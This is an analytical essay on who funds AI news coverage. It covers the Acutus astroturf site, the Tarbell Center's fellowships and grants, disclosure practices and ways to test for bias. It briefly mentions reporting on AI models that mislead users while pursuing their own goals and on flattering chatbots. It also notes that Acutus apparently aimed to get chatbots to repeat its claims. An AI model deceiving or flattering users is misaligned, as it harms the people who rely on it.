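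In a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the super PAC Leading the Future said that it had not known about Acutus, that a vendor appeared to have used the platform, and that the vendor no longer worked for it. The statement is evidence that a contractor used Acutus, but it doesn't establish who owned the site or whether Leading the Future's money paid for any article. Most of the articles had nothing to do with AI, which fits a site run by a public relations firm for many clients better than one built for a single super PAC.

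Johnston is an interested party, because his organisation campaigns against the companies he investigates and, he wrote, an anonymous account from the same political network had attacked him personally. A reader complained that Model Republic's own "about" page named no author, and asked Johnston to say where his funding came from. Anyone could inspect the code, so his bias matters more for the claims about motive and money.

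### OpenAI's part

OpenAI didn't answer Landymore's questions about Acutus before he published. By August it had distanced itself from the site and similar operations, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). OpenAI had published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) on June 1, after employees pressed Lehane on the subject. In it, the company stated that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

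Nathan Leamer has described the relationship differently. He runs Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. In May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say." Leading the Future replied that none of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Lehane has acknowledged advising on the super PAC's creation but says he is no longer involved.

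Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The super PAC has to report its donors, so a false denial about it would be easy to catch, but outsiders can't check the nonprofit's accounts in the same way. Transformer isn't disinterested either, since its main funder supports many of the groups that Leading the Future opposes. There is good evidence of Brockman's funding and Lehane's early advice, but OpenAI's control of the super PAC is not well established, and nothing here shows that OpenAI knew about Acutus.

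The site had little visible effect. It had almost no readers, and by August it had published nothing new since Johnston's article. Acutus gave AI companies' crawlers liberal permission to collect its articles and added files meant for chatbots, so its operators may also have hoped that chatbots would repeat its claims. It offered the articles free to other publishers as well. There is no evidence that either plan worked.

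### Paid influencers

Build American AI also paid to reach people who don't read the news. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 per TikTok video, to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. According to Obsolete, Lorenz learned of the campaign when someone offered her money to join it. The agency running it said it reported directly to Vlasto. OpenAI told Wired that it had not funded or otherwise supported either group.

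Lorenz and Johnston then linked Build American AI to anonymous X accounts, including one that mocked people worried about AI and another that pretended to belong to such a person and posted violent imagery. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several such accounts. It was the second time in a few months that the network had blamed a contractor for disguised political messages.

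## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over donors behind AI reporting

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, in its court fight with Elon Musk. Two of the recipients, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, helped uncover The Wire by Acutus in spring 2026. Futurism quotes Johnston as saying that OpenAI asked about every former employee and every congressional office his group had spoken to. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding.

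OpenAI then complained to NBC in private. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company objected to the story's funding, not its reporting. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known that the Institute, which the story presented as the target of a powerful company, helped to finance the organisation that paid the reporter. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a gift of $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants, which are separate from the fellowship. That is 1% of all the grants to the Tarbell Center recorded in Manifund's database, though the share was somewhat larger in 2025, before Coefficient Giving's biggest grant. A gift to one programme can free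 up money for another, so there was a conflict of interest, but a small one. It had little bearing on whether the story was true, since Calvin had himself described his subpoenas in public.

### What the Examiner and Semafor found

Soon afterwards the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, it found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The article gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters, so it does not show whether they wrote about these topics more than their colleagues did.

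Many of its examples, including deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use, also fit the theory badly. AI safety advocates may well welcome such stories, but so would donors such as Omidyar and Ford, who wanted less attention on hypothetical disasters. Of the examples, the stories about models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals come closest to the severe risks that worry Tarbell's main donors.

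The Examiner reported some evidence against its own thesis. The fellow at the South China Morning Post wrote about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. The Examiner added, as a point against the fellows, that negative headlines attract more readers. But that gives any reporter a reason to write negative stories about AI, regardless of who pays their salary.

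Its better point was about staffing. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs in October. When a newsroom loses reporters on other subjects and keeps an AI reporter whose salary an outside funder pays, AI makes up a larger share of its coverage, even if that reporter writes exactly what any colleague would have.

Semafor's report followed on December 7. By then, Time had hosted four fellows and The Verge had hosted several. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' own editors, but none would discuss the arrangements on the record. Semafor had also hosted a fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani gave no reason, so the episode is hard to use as evidence for either side.

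Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said Coefficient Giving was not involved in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment.

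Tani himself credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, but thought editors should still hesitate to take reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on such a big story. He didn't name any article he considered biased. He worried that a newsroom could lose trust through an arrangement that looks bad, even if every story is sound.

### The $7,600 article

By June 2026 the argument had moved to Tarbell's grants for individual stories. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, by Jordan Schachtel, reported that Tarbell paid journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article, with some grants as high as $20,000. Schachtel says the average comes from Tarbell's published accounts. The maximum is correct, and the average falls within the range of $1,000 to $20,000 that Otoibhi gives for that summer's round.

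A Tarbell grant may have to cover the reporter's expenses as well as their pay. At the median American reporter's salary, $7,600 pays for a little over six weeks of work, while the prize-winning investigations that Hamilton studied took about six months. Tarbell's grants look fairly ordinary beside the Pulitzer Center's fellowships, which mostly fund investigations of present harms. Each fellow receives up to $25,000 over ten months, according to the center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*.

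*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a commentary by Amuse on X that builds on Schachtel's article, claimed in its subtitle that journalists were making "$7,600-$20,000 an Article". But $7,600 is the average, and the minimum is $1,000.

Schachtel's underlying point still holds after the correction. A freelancer choosing between two subjects may well pick the one that comes with $7,600, and thousands of dollars can determine whether a small outlet runs an investigation. Tarbell would agree, since it tells donors that grants produce stories nobody would otherwise have written.

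### Tarbell's rules and the missing notes

Tarbell describes one firewall that keeps donors out of its choice of fellows and stories, and another that keeps Tarbell out of newsrooms' editorial decisions. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." According to The Dossier's summary of the grant rules, an independent panel scores applications, Tarbell's staff don't see stories before publication, and each published story carries a line about the grant.

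Amuse on X, a hostile source with little reason to flatter Tarbell, reports two more rules in *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*. Tarbell refuses donations from the companies that build the most advanced AI. Crosson told Fox News in August 2026 that newsrooms must disclose the fellowship on the reporter's author page.

Some outlets apparently didn't tell readers that Tarbell was paying their reporters. *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), a Fox News report of August 4, named Time and The Verge. If Crosson described the rule correctly, an outlet that leaves out the disclosure is breaking the terms on which it got a reporter. Tarbell could insist on the disclosure because it pays the salary.

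Six weeks later Schachtel posted that Tarbell funded two of the three reporters behind Time's cover story on AI that improves itself, and that Time hadn't disclosed it. The conservative site Townhall repeated the charge in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), but qualified it with "reportedly" and described the two, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, more loosely as "affiliated" with Tarbell. That word could describe a current fellow or someone whose fellowship ended years ago. The third reporter, Naomi Nix, had joined Time's staff from the Washington Post in August, according to TIME (2026).

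Readers have a strong claim to know who is paying a reporter now, and a weaker one to know who paid three years ago. Tarbell could settle such cases by specifying how long the notes should continue after its funding ends.

Practice has varied a good deal:

| Outlet | When | What readers were told | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | October 2025 | Nothing at first, then a note in the story after OpenAI complained | Tani |
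| Time | August and September 2026 | Reportedly nothing | Briceno, Townhall |
| The Verge | August 2026 | Reportedly nothing | Briceno |
| The Verge | November 2026 | The page identified the writer as a senior Tarbell fellow | Amuse on X |
| USA Today | November 2026 | A note in the article | Amuse on X |
| Understanding AI | When it hired its fellow | An email to paying subscribers saying that Tarbell had paid him until then | Understanding AI |

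The Verge seems to have changed its practice after the Fox report, though two observations by different critics are weak evidence of that. The table also leaves out every case that no critic mentioned, so it can't show how common omissions are.

Commercial newsrooms often have no written policy on disclosing their funders. Media Impact Funders, the Lenfest Institute and the research organisation NORC surveyed newsrooms about their funding, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported the results. Of the 138 for-profit newsrooms that had taken grant or foundation money, 72% had no such policy, while 68% of the 293 nonprofit news organisations had one. Many of Tarbell's hosts are for-profit companies, so Tarbell's disclosure rule may be the only one that applies.

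### The selection argument

Critics have mostly stopped claiming that donors tell reporters what to write. Schachtel concedes that there are no orders to find. The argument he and others make instead has four premises:

1. Tarbell's donors hold firm views about AI, and some have had a financial interest in an AI company.
2. Through Tarbell, these donors decide who gets paid to report on AI.
3. The people chosen write differently from the reporters that newsrooms would otherwise have had.
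4. Readers can't allow for the difference, because nobody tells them about the money.

If all four are true, donors can change what the public reads without breaching any firewall. Amuse on X compares them to a patron who never instructs painters but commissions only those whose work he already loves, so the galleries eventually fill with one style even though nobody ordered it.

The donors have public views on AI and a financial interest in it. Dustin Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as the Washington Examiner noted. Amuse on X reports that Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and that Moskovitz invested alongside him. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn account for 97% of the grants to Tarbell in Manifund's database.

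Schachtel called Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic, which leaves out that he and Cari Tuna moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025. They presumably gave up the personal profit from that stake, but the nonprofit would have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

Critics think Anthropic gains when reporters alarm the public, because the company favours regulation that they expect to burden its competitors. But Open Philanthropy set out its concerns about transformative AI in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. It seems more likely that he backed the company because of his views than that he adopted the views to protect his shares. Still, the policies that fit his views now often benefit his investment too, and an outsider can't tell which of the two motivated a particular grant.

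Editors make the final choice of fellows from a pool that Tarbell has approved, a step the argument leaves out. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell's website says the criteria for that pool are "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." Editors at Bloomberg or the Los Angeles Times have no obvious reason to want an activist.

The Dossier points out that Tarbell's own staff decide on grants when the judges disagree, which gives the staff the most influence over the closest decisions. According to Amuse on X, one of the judges is Casey Newton of Platformer. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

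Tarbell openly filters pitches by subject, which is a cruder filter than opinion. The round that closed in July 2026 asked for pitches in six areas, which Otoibhi lists as accountability reporting on frontier companies, policy and politics, explainers, use by governments and militaries, effects on jobs, and China. A reporter who wanted to write about AI finding new drugs would have to present the story as an explainer. A writer who thinks the danger of catastrophe is exaggerated could pitch in any of the six areas, but the list steers reporters towards stories about power and its misuse.

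I worry more about how dependence on one donor affects the institution than about how it affects any single choice. Coefficient Giving has supplied 89% of the recorded money, and Tarbell's staff know it could decline to renew. That gives it influence even without picking fellows, and a firewall can't remove this pressure.

Amuse on X tried to test the selection directly by applying for a Tarbell grant in 2026. It said beforehand that a refusal would make Tarbell's grants page a record of "a viewpoint purchased." In November it reported that Tarbell had rejected its writer, along with every journalist he knew who was favourable to AI or even neutral.

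It was a poor test because most competitive schemes reject most applicants, he gave no numbers, and he had attacked Tarbell in public before it made a decision. He also objected to the form's questions about applicants' past work and plans, which any funder would have to ask to assess a pitch. A fair test would compare acceptance rates for matched pitches from reporters with similar records, some sceptical of AI's dangers and some worried about them. Tarbell could provide a simpler check by publishing examples of sceptical projects it has funded.

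Tani wrote that some of the fellows' work was positive about AI and some was critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that the money serves Anthropic. However, he cited no particular articles, and the fellows' work could still favor Anthropic overall despite a few exceptions.

In November 2026, critics thought they had found bias in news coverage of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The New York Times had reported on his relationship with a woman said to have links to Chinese intelligence. Within four days, seven of Tarbell's 24 current fellows had bylines or credits on the story, according to Amuse on X, which called the coverage a campaign. Huang resigned that week. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the links might be only circumstantial, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

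Seven bylines do not by themselves show that there was a campaign. This was one of the biggest technology stories of the year, editors assign such stories to the people who cover AI, and none of the six reporters who broke it for the Times came from Tarbell. The headline of the Amuse article refers to journalists who "demanded" a resignation, but the fellows' articles it describes were about national security, the chip trade and Nvidia's future. A useful comparison would require counting the AI reporters without Tarbell money who wrote similar stories in the same four days.

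Shakeel Hashim did demand it in Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, which ran his article "Jensen Huang should resign" on November 9. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a hostile account of the affair, reports that the article carried no note about funding. Transformer's rules require a note only on stories about its funders, and Nvidia isn't one. But Nvidia was fighting Anthropic over chip exports to China, and Transformer's main donor had backed Anthropic, so readers would have had good reason to want that connection disclosed.

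Schachtel's article opens with the line at the end of funded stories that discloses a Tarbell grant. It later asserts that readers have "no way of knowing" why the story exists, which the disclosure at least partly contradicts. His complaint makes more sense if it is about the donors behind Tarbell, whom the line doesn't name. Most readers have never heard of Tarbell, and few will look up its list of funders.

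Donors who fund both a reporter's fellowship and her source's employer create a harder problem. On November 10, USA Today and The Dispatch both ran articles by Tarbell fellows that quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, according to Amuse on X. USA Today disclosed its reporter's fellowship, but not that two of the fellowship's donors also supported her source's employer.

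The same donors also support fellows in congressional offices and research centres that reporters quote. Amuse on X calls this "one voice speaking through three microphones." That overstates the donors' influence, since they often pay people who already agreed with them and would have spoken anyway. But agreement among three experts is weaker evidence when one donor picked all three. The critics have the same problem on a smaller scale, because Townhall's charge against Time and Amuse's figure for grants both came from Schachtel.

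Such overlap makes even neutral advice hard to find. Tani asked a leading thinker on nonprofit media ethics about the fellowship, but the person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Journalism's trade bodies have begun to address funders' conflicts of interest. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, released a toolkit for foundations whose board members, staff or donors have ties to organisations that their grantees report on, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. Poynter names everyone who gives it $50,000 or more. For a Tarbell fellow, one more sentence in the note would provide much of the needed disclosure. It could name Coefficient Giving as the main funder and, when a story concerns Anthropic or its rivals, mention that Coefficient Giving's founders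 have invested in Anthropic.

### Evidence from other subjects

Foundations paid for reporting on health, climate and poverty long before they paid for reporting on AI, so researchers have had time to study whether donors influence coverage. The media scholars Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright published *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* in 2019, based on 74 interviews with people involved in nonprofit international news, including journalists and foundation staff. They found that the funding changed journalists' work, even though foundations did not try to control the content directly. Journalists produced longer stories outside the main news agenda, on themes that foundations cared about, and took on tasks other than reporting, such as showing that their stories had an impact.

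That is close to what the selection argument predicts about subjects. It is much weaker evidence about whether a funded reporter reaches different conclusions from an unfunded one. Interviews can also miss such a difference, because a journalist may not notice a gradual change in his own judgement or may not want to admit it.

Both findings have parallels in AI reporting. The Pulitzer Center now requires each of its AI fellows to carry out an "impact plan" alongside their investigation, and will have them meet civil society groups to discuss how to hold AI's makers to account. It also says that big technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A critic who doubts Tarbell's fellows because of their funder's opinions should have the same doubts about the Pulitzer Center's.

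Similar disputes occur outside AI reporting too. In July 2026 the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat* reported that the Outrider Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, was supporting a reporter on nuclear threats at CNN. He had previously had a similar arrangement at USA Today. CNN replied that it kept full editorial control, much as Tarbell's hosts do. The Free Beacon didn't show that any of his stories was wrong.

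The 2019 research by Scott and his colleagues looked at international nonprofit news, where many of the outlets needed foundation money to exist. Bloomberg doesn't need Tarbell, and its editors can reject a Tarbell fellow's story without risking the company, so the pressure on them should be weaker. Transformer is much closer to the outlets in the study.

Donors may have more influence over AI reporting than over health reporting, for two reasons. The field is small enough that a class of 16 or 20 fellows can noticeably change who covers it, which would be hard in health reporting.

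The founders of health foundations have also seldom invested in the companies their reporters cover, as some donors behind AI reporting have. On balance, the research gives good reason to expect donor funding to affect which stories get written, but only weak reason to expect it to slant them.

### A comparison that could settle it

A researcher could compare fellows' AI articles with those of their colleagues in the same newsroom. This would involve collecting every AI article that a desk published over a year, removing the bylines, and having people who don't know the study's purpose classify each one by its subject, whom it quotes, whether it treats AI as mainly dangerous or useful, and which companies it criticises. Fellows and colleagues on the same desk share editors, readers and news events, so a consistent difference between them would be hard to attribute to the outlet.

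It could still reflect experience or assignments. An editor might give the fellow all the technical safety stories because the fellow is the one who understands them. Comparing fellows' articles from before and after they joined would help show whether they already held their views when they arrived, though some had published too little beforehand to compare.

Tarbell has better data, because it rejects far more applicants than it accepts and some of those it rejects become reporters anyway. Applicants who narrowly missed a place probably resemble those who narrowly got one, so comparing their later work would isolate the fellowship's effect. Including applicants who never came close would show the effect of selection. For reporting grants, the judges' scores would identify the near misses precisely.

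The number of fellows limits what anyone could detect. Suppose 30% of ordinary AI articles concern severe risks, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of noticing if the fellows' share is 40%. A standard approximation gives the articles needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

p is the average of the two shares, 0.35, and d is their difference, 0.10, so n is about 364. But articles by the same reporter tend to resemble each other. If each fellow wrote 30 articles and the correlation between any two of them was 0.1, the researcher would need 3.9 times as many articles, or about 1,420. That would take around 47 fellows, more than the classes of 2025 and 2026 combined. A study could detect a large slant now, but would need another class or two of fellows to detect a modest one.

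A desk comparison would also miss the effect of adding a reporter. If a newsroom gains a fellow and publishes 30 more AI stories, its coverage has changed even if the fellow writes exactly as colleagues do. To measure that effect, a researcher would track AI's share of all stories at host newsrooms before and after a fellow arrives, then subtract the change over the same months at newsrooms that wanted a fellow and didn't get one.

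## October 2026: grants to whole newsrooms

Until October 2026, the Tarbell Center paid for journalism at other outlets one reporter or one story at a time. On October 5 it announced a fund for whole teams and publications, saying it aimed to give at least $10 million by the end of 2027. According to Roush, the grants can pay for a new reporting team, investigative unit or section at an existing outlet, or for a new media venture or series. Newsrooms and media ventures can apply until December 11, 2026.

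*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and that a few projects could get several million. Tarbell's grants for single stories go up to $20,000. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said the fund would also let the center support a wider range of perspectives.

A year earlier, the Tarbell Center (2025) had told donors it would try out the idea in 2026 with only $500,000. Its first two grants totaled $730,000. If later grants average about the same size, the rest of the $10 million will pay for roughly 25 more.

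### NPR and *Machine Gods*

The larger of the two grants, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, the show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that NPR distributes. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power, according to Tani. Tarbell named both recipients when it opened applications, so it must have chosen them before other newsrooms could apply.

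According to Abu-Fadel, Newton had already worked with Tarbell through Platformer. Giving a fund's first grant to a past partner would be easier to defend if the partner had won it in an open round.

Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions during that earlier work, but this account is second-hand, and Roose benefits from the new grant. In NPR's announcement of the show, Roose complained that most AI coverage is "either cheerleading or doomsaying". Someone hired to spread alarm would be unlikely to say that, but the quote comes from a press release, and the episodes will be better evidence.

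NPR's newsroom was short of money when its grant arrived. In 2025 Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from NPR, the television network PBS and their member stations. In spring 2026 NPR's chief executive described the effects in the Medill Local News Initiative's *NPR CEO Katherine Maher Discusses Recent Restructuring and Adapting to Federal Defunding*. NPR had an $8 million budget gap and expected $15 million less in fees from stations and lower income from corporate sponsors. It was offering buyouts to about 300 newsroom employees and would accept up to 30 of them.

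NPR had also just announced two gifts worth $113 million, including $80 million from the philanthropist Connie Ballmer. The donors had set the money aside for technology and the station network, so NPR couldn't use it to close the gap. Maher said the gifts also allowed NPR to cut the stations' fees, so some of the lost income was NPR's own choice.

Tarbell's $250,000 equals about 3% of the gap. It would pay four reporters the national median salary for a year, before benefits, and probably fewer at NPR. The grant gives Tarbell little power over NPR as a whole, but it matters a good deal to one team. Because the money is only for AI coverage, it shifts a newsroom that was cutting staff toward that subject, as happened when NBC kept a Tarbell fellow through its layoffs.

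NPR may well have wanted more AI coverage even without the grant. Brett Neely, an editor who oversees that coverage, said in NPR's *For reporters covering AI* (2026) that audience interest had risen after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety concerns. If NPR would have paid for some of the extra coverage itself, the grant freed that money for other work.

Maher had stated NPR's independence as a general principle in the spring, months before the grant, when she said that it serves the public interest "and nobody else". Neely was more specific about editorial judgment in an interview broadcast five days after Tarbell's announcement. He wanted to explain fears for humanity and separate the hyperbole from the real concerns, but he also thought that reporters should discuss "what's happening here and now" and not only whether someone was building Skynet, the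 murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Tarbell's main donors worry most about severe future risks, so at least one of the editors responsible for AI at NPR doesn't entirely share their priorities.

Trade publications mostly relayed the news of the fund. Editor and Publisher reprinted the opening of Tani's article. Roush's item kept Tarbell's wording, including a promise that "our grantees maintain complete autonomy over their reporting." Abu-Fadel added that Coefficient Giving's backing raised questions about how Tarbell separates its own interests from the journalism it supports.

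### Who pays for the fund

The entry for the Tarbell Center in Manifund's database of AI safety grants records these receipts since 2022:

| Donor | Gifts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Six donors through Manifund, since refunded | 6 | $28,650 | 0.1% |
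| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | 1 | $10,543 | Under 0.1% |
| All donors | 17 | $25,993,457 | |

The list is incomplete. The Civic Tech Field Guide's page on the Tarbell Center names seven other backers without giving amounts, but Coefficient's share would fall to 80% only if they had given about $2.9 million in total.

Coefficient became this dominant only recently. Its early support included the grant to Training for Good for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy first listed that grant at $575,000, and it later rose to $999,000, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. That grant and two others totaled about $4.7 million, so Coefficient's remaining two grants must total about $18.4 million.

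Those two grants probably arrived between September 2025 and June 2026. In September 2025, Tarbell was still trying to raise $6.4 million for its 2026 plans, which would be strange if it already had nearly three times that amount. The database lists no grant from Coefficient after June 18, 2026. The two grants raised Coefficient's share of Tarbell's recorded receipts from about 70% to about 90%.

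Coefficient had therefore committed the money months before Tarbell announced the fund, though it may have given it for another purpose. The other donors in the table have given about $2.9 million in total, less than a third of the $10 million Tarbell now plans to hand out. Unless Tarbell has found a large new donor, most of the $10 million has to come from Coefficient.

Tarbell planned to increase its annual budget from $4 million in 2025 to $14 million by 2027. Coefficient's $18.4 million would cover about 16 months at the 2027 rate. Tallinn gave another $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026, enough for about three weeks at that rate. Tarbell will therefore soon need another very large gift, and Coefficient is the only one of its known donors that has made one.

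These sums are hard to reconcile with Abu-Fadel's report that Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 over the past four years, largely through programs for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects. That figure can't include the fellowship, because sixteen fellows on at least $50,000 each would have cost $800,000 in 2025 alone. It probably covers only the story grants, because the article gives their range as $1,000 to $20,000. At The Dossier's calculated average of $7,600, $400,000 would pay for about 53 grants, which is plausible for a program that had funded more than 25 projects by September 2025.

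The $400,000 figure is low even for story grants. Tarbell planned $1.15 million of them for 2025 and 2026 alone, so either it fell well short of its plans or the figure is out of date. Abu-Fadel's article was also an AI-drafted, human-edited summary of Semafor's report, and the drafting may have garbled what the $400,000 covered. Comparing that figure with the new $10 million exaggerates Tarbell's growth, because the center had already spent far more than $400,000 on reporters' pay.

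### The Manifund refund

Eleven days before announcing the fund, Tarbell refunded the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because the site had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, of the FTX fraud case. Tarbell also said that it would no longer advertise for funding or accept money through the site. Manifund's database still lists the six gifts, which add up to the refunded sum.

No one has suggested that any of the six donors had done anything wrong. Tarbell was protecting its reputation, which matters more than usual because it asks newsrooms to accept its money and its reporters. FTX's collapse had embarrassed effective altruism, and a critic could easily have made a headline out of the connection.

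Tarbell was concerned about who handled the money, but it has been more relaxed about what donors hope it will do. One of the six, Nick Saraev, who makes videos about AI, gave $1,000. He wrote on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that publicly validating ideas such as misalignment could build concern about risks that most people consider science fiction. He was hoping for persuasion, which Tarbell says it doesn't do, though every charity has some donors with their own aims, and $1,000 buys no influence.

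The refund shows that Tarbell will give up money to protect its reputation, at least when the amount is about a thousandth of its receipts. But Tarbell would have to close most of its programs if it turned down Coefficient's money over a disagreement.

### Paying for a desk instead of a story

A reporter who applies for a story grant has to describe the story before doing most of the reporting. The funder's panel then compares the pitches, so it affects which individual stories get written. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the reporter has an awkward choice, because the grant was for that idea.

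With a desk grant, Tarbell approves the team's general subject once, and the editor decides what the team does each week. NPR's editors can drop a weak lead about lobbying and move the reporter to something better without asking anyone. They can also publish a story that Tarbell would never have chosen as a pitch. The fund still has priority subjects, so the selection effect remains, but it applies to the whole desk and much less to any one article.

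Losing a desk's grant is harder on an outlet than losing a story grant. An outlet that fails to get a second story grant loses one story, but an outlet whose desk grant runs out has to find the money for several salaries or let people go. Its editors also know that the funder will look at the desk's record before deciding on renewal. Even if Tarbell's firewalls stop anyone from giving orders, editors can still guess what would please a funder.

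Smaller grants create less dependence, but they also buy less. Press Forward, an American nonprofit that supports local news, gave $20 million to 205 local newsrooms over two years. According to a summary published with Deck (2024), *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program*, the newsrooms could use the money as they liked. It helped some of them fill gaps and try new things, but two grants of $50,000 didn't go far toward hiring. Tarbell's minimum grant is also $50,000. Outlets that receive close to the minimum may be able to pay for a series or some freelancers, while those near the top of the range can hire people but may later be unable to keep them.

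Several donors can reduce the pressure by pooling their money. Press Forward's Chicago chapter collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for immigration reporting and divided it among 12 news organisations. Its director, Tracy Baim, said in the Los Angeles Times article *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) that some foundations avoid funding journalism for fear of being accused of influencing coverage, and that a pooled fund "mitigates those risks". The donors still chose the subject, but each gave about a twelfth of the money on average, so a newsroom would have little reason to worry about offending any one of them. The Public Media Bridge Fund, which helps stations that lost federal money, has raised $87 million from more than 1,500 donors, according to Kurz in *Public Media Receives $10M from Knight Foundation*.

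Most of the money Tarbell passes on comes from one donor, although it looks like a pooled fund to newsrooms because it has many donors and makes its own decisions. It could lower the risk for newsrooms by committing to several years of funding at the start and gradually reducing its payments as each outlet takes over the salaries. OpenAI's deal with Axios at least gives the new local newsrooms three years to find other income.

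Renewal also depends on how well AI companies do. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of AI safety money depended on AI companies listing their shares, which Anthropic has since done. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. His *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that the estimate from Anthropic's model Claude was 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher.

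These are guesses, and Coefficient could choose to keep funding journalism through a downturn. Rising share prices could just as easily leave Tarbell with more money than it can spend well. But a crash is when readers would most need reporters who understand AI companies' finances, and a newsroom whose AI desk depends on this money could be cutting jobs then.

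## What specialist and grant-funded reporters write about

When the Tarbell Center opened its October fund, it published a new list of the subjects it most wants reporters to cover. Applicants shape their pitches to fit such lists, so the lists are a good guide to what a funder is looking for. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, carried Tarbell's 2025 list, and Roush reported the two later ones:

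| Subject | 2025 story grants | Mid-2026 story grants | October 2026 newsroom grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Policy | National and international policymaking | Policy and politics | Policy in the US, UK and EU |
| Lobbying and campaign finance | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Incidents | Potential harms | Not listed | Incident reporting |
| Explainers | AI's capabilities and safeguards | Explainers and analysis | Foundational explainers and analysis |
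| Government and militaries | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Jobs | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| China | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Wider change | How AI might reshape society "(or not)" | Not listed | AI's transformative potential |

Lobbying is not as new a subject as the table suggests. Roush reported that Tarbell had already asked, in its January 2026 call for pitches, for stories that track "the influences shaping AI policy". That summer Tarbell said the work it wanted included "following the money", according to *DEADLINE*, a notice from the American science writers' group CASW. But giving lobbying its own entry makes it easier for a newsroom to propose a whole team to cover it.

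Tarbell's donors have a stake in that reporting, because they also support groups that Leading the Future opposes. Coverage of the rival network backed by Anthropic will be a good test of the reporters' independence.

Incident reporting fits Tarbell's argument that trained reporters can spot a "warning shot". The reason government and military uses disappeared is less clear. A newsroom could still cover the Pentagon's contracts under the heading of leading AI companies, but a small outlet that wanted a reporter on police software would have more trouble finding a suitable heading.

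The 2025 list included the question of whether AI would reshape society "(or not)". The October list has only "AI's transformative potential", which sounds less welcoming to a sceptic, though a sceptic could still write about it. None of the lists mentions extinction, catastrophe, discrimination, schools or the environment. But Tarbell paid for a package of stories on AI's energy use, so topics missing from the lists can still get funding.

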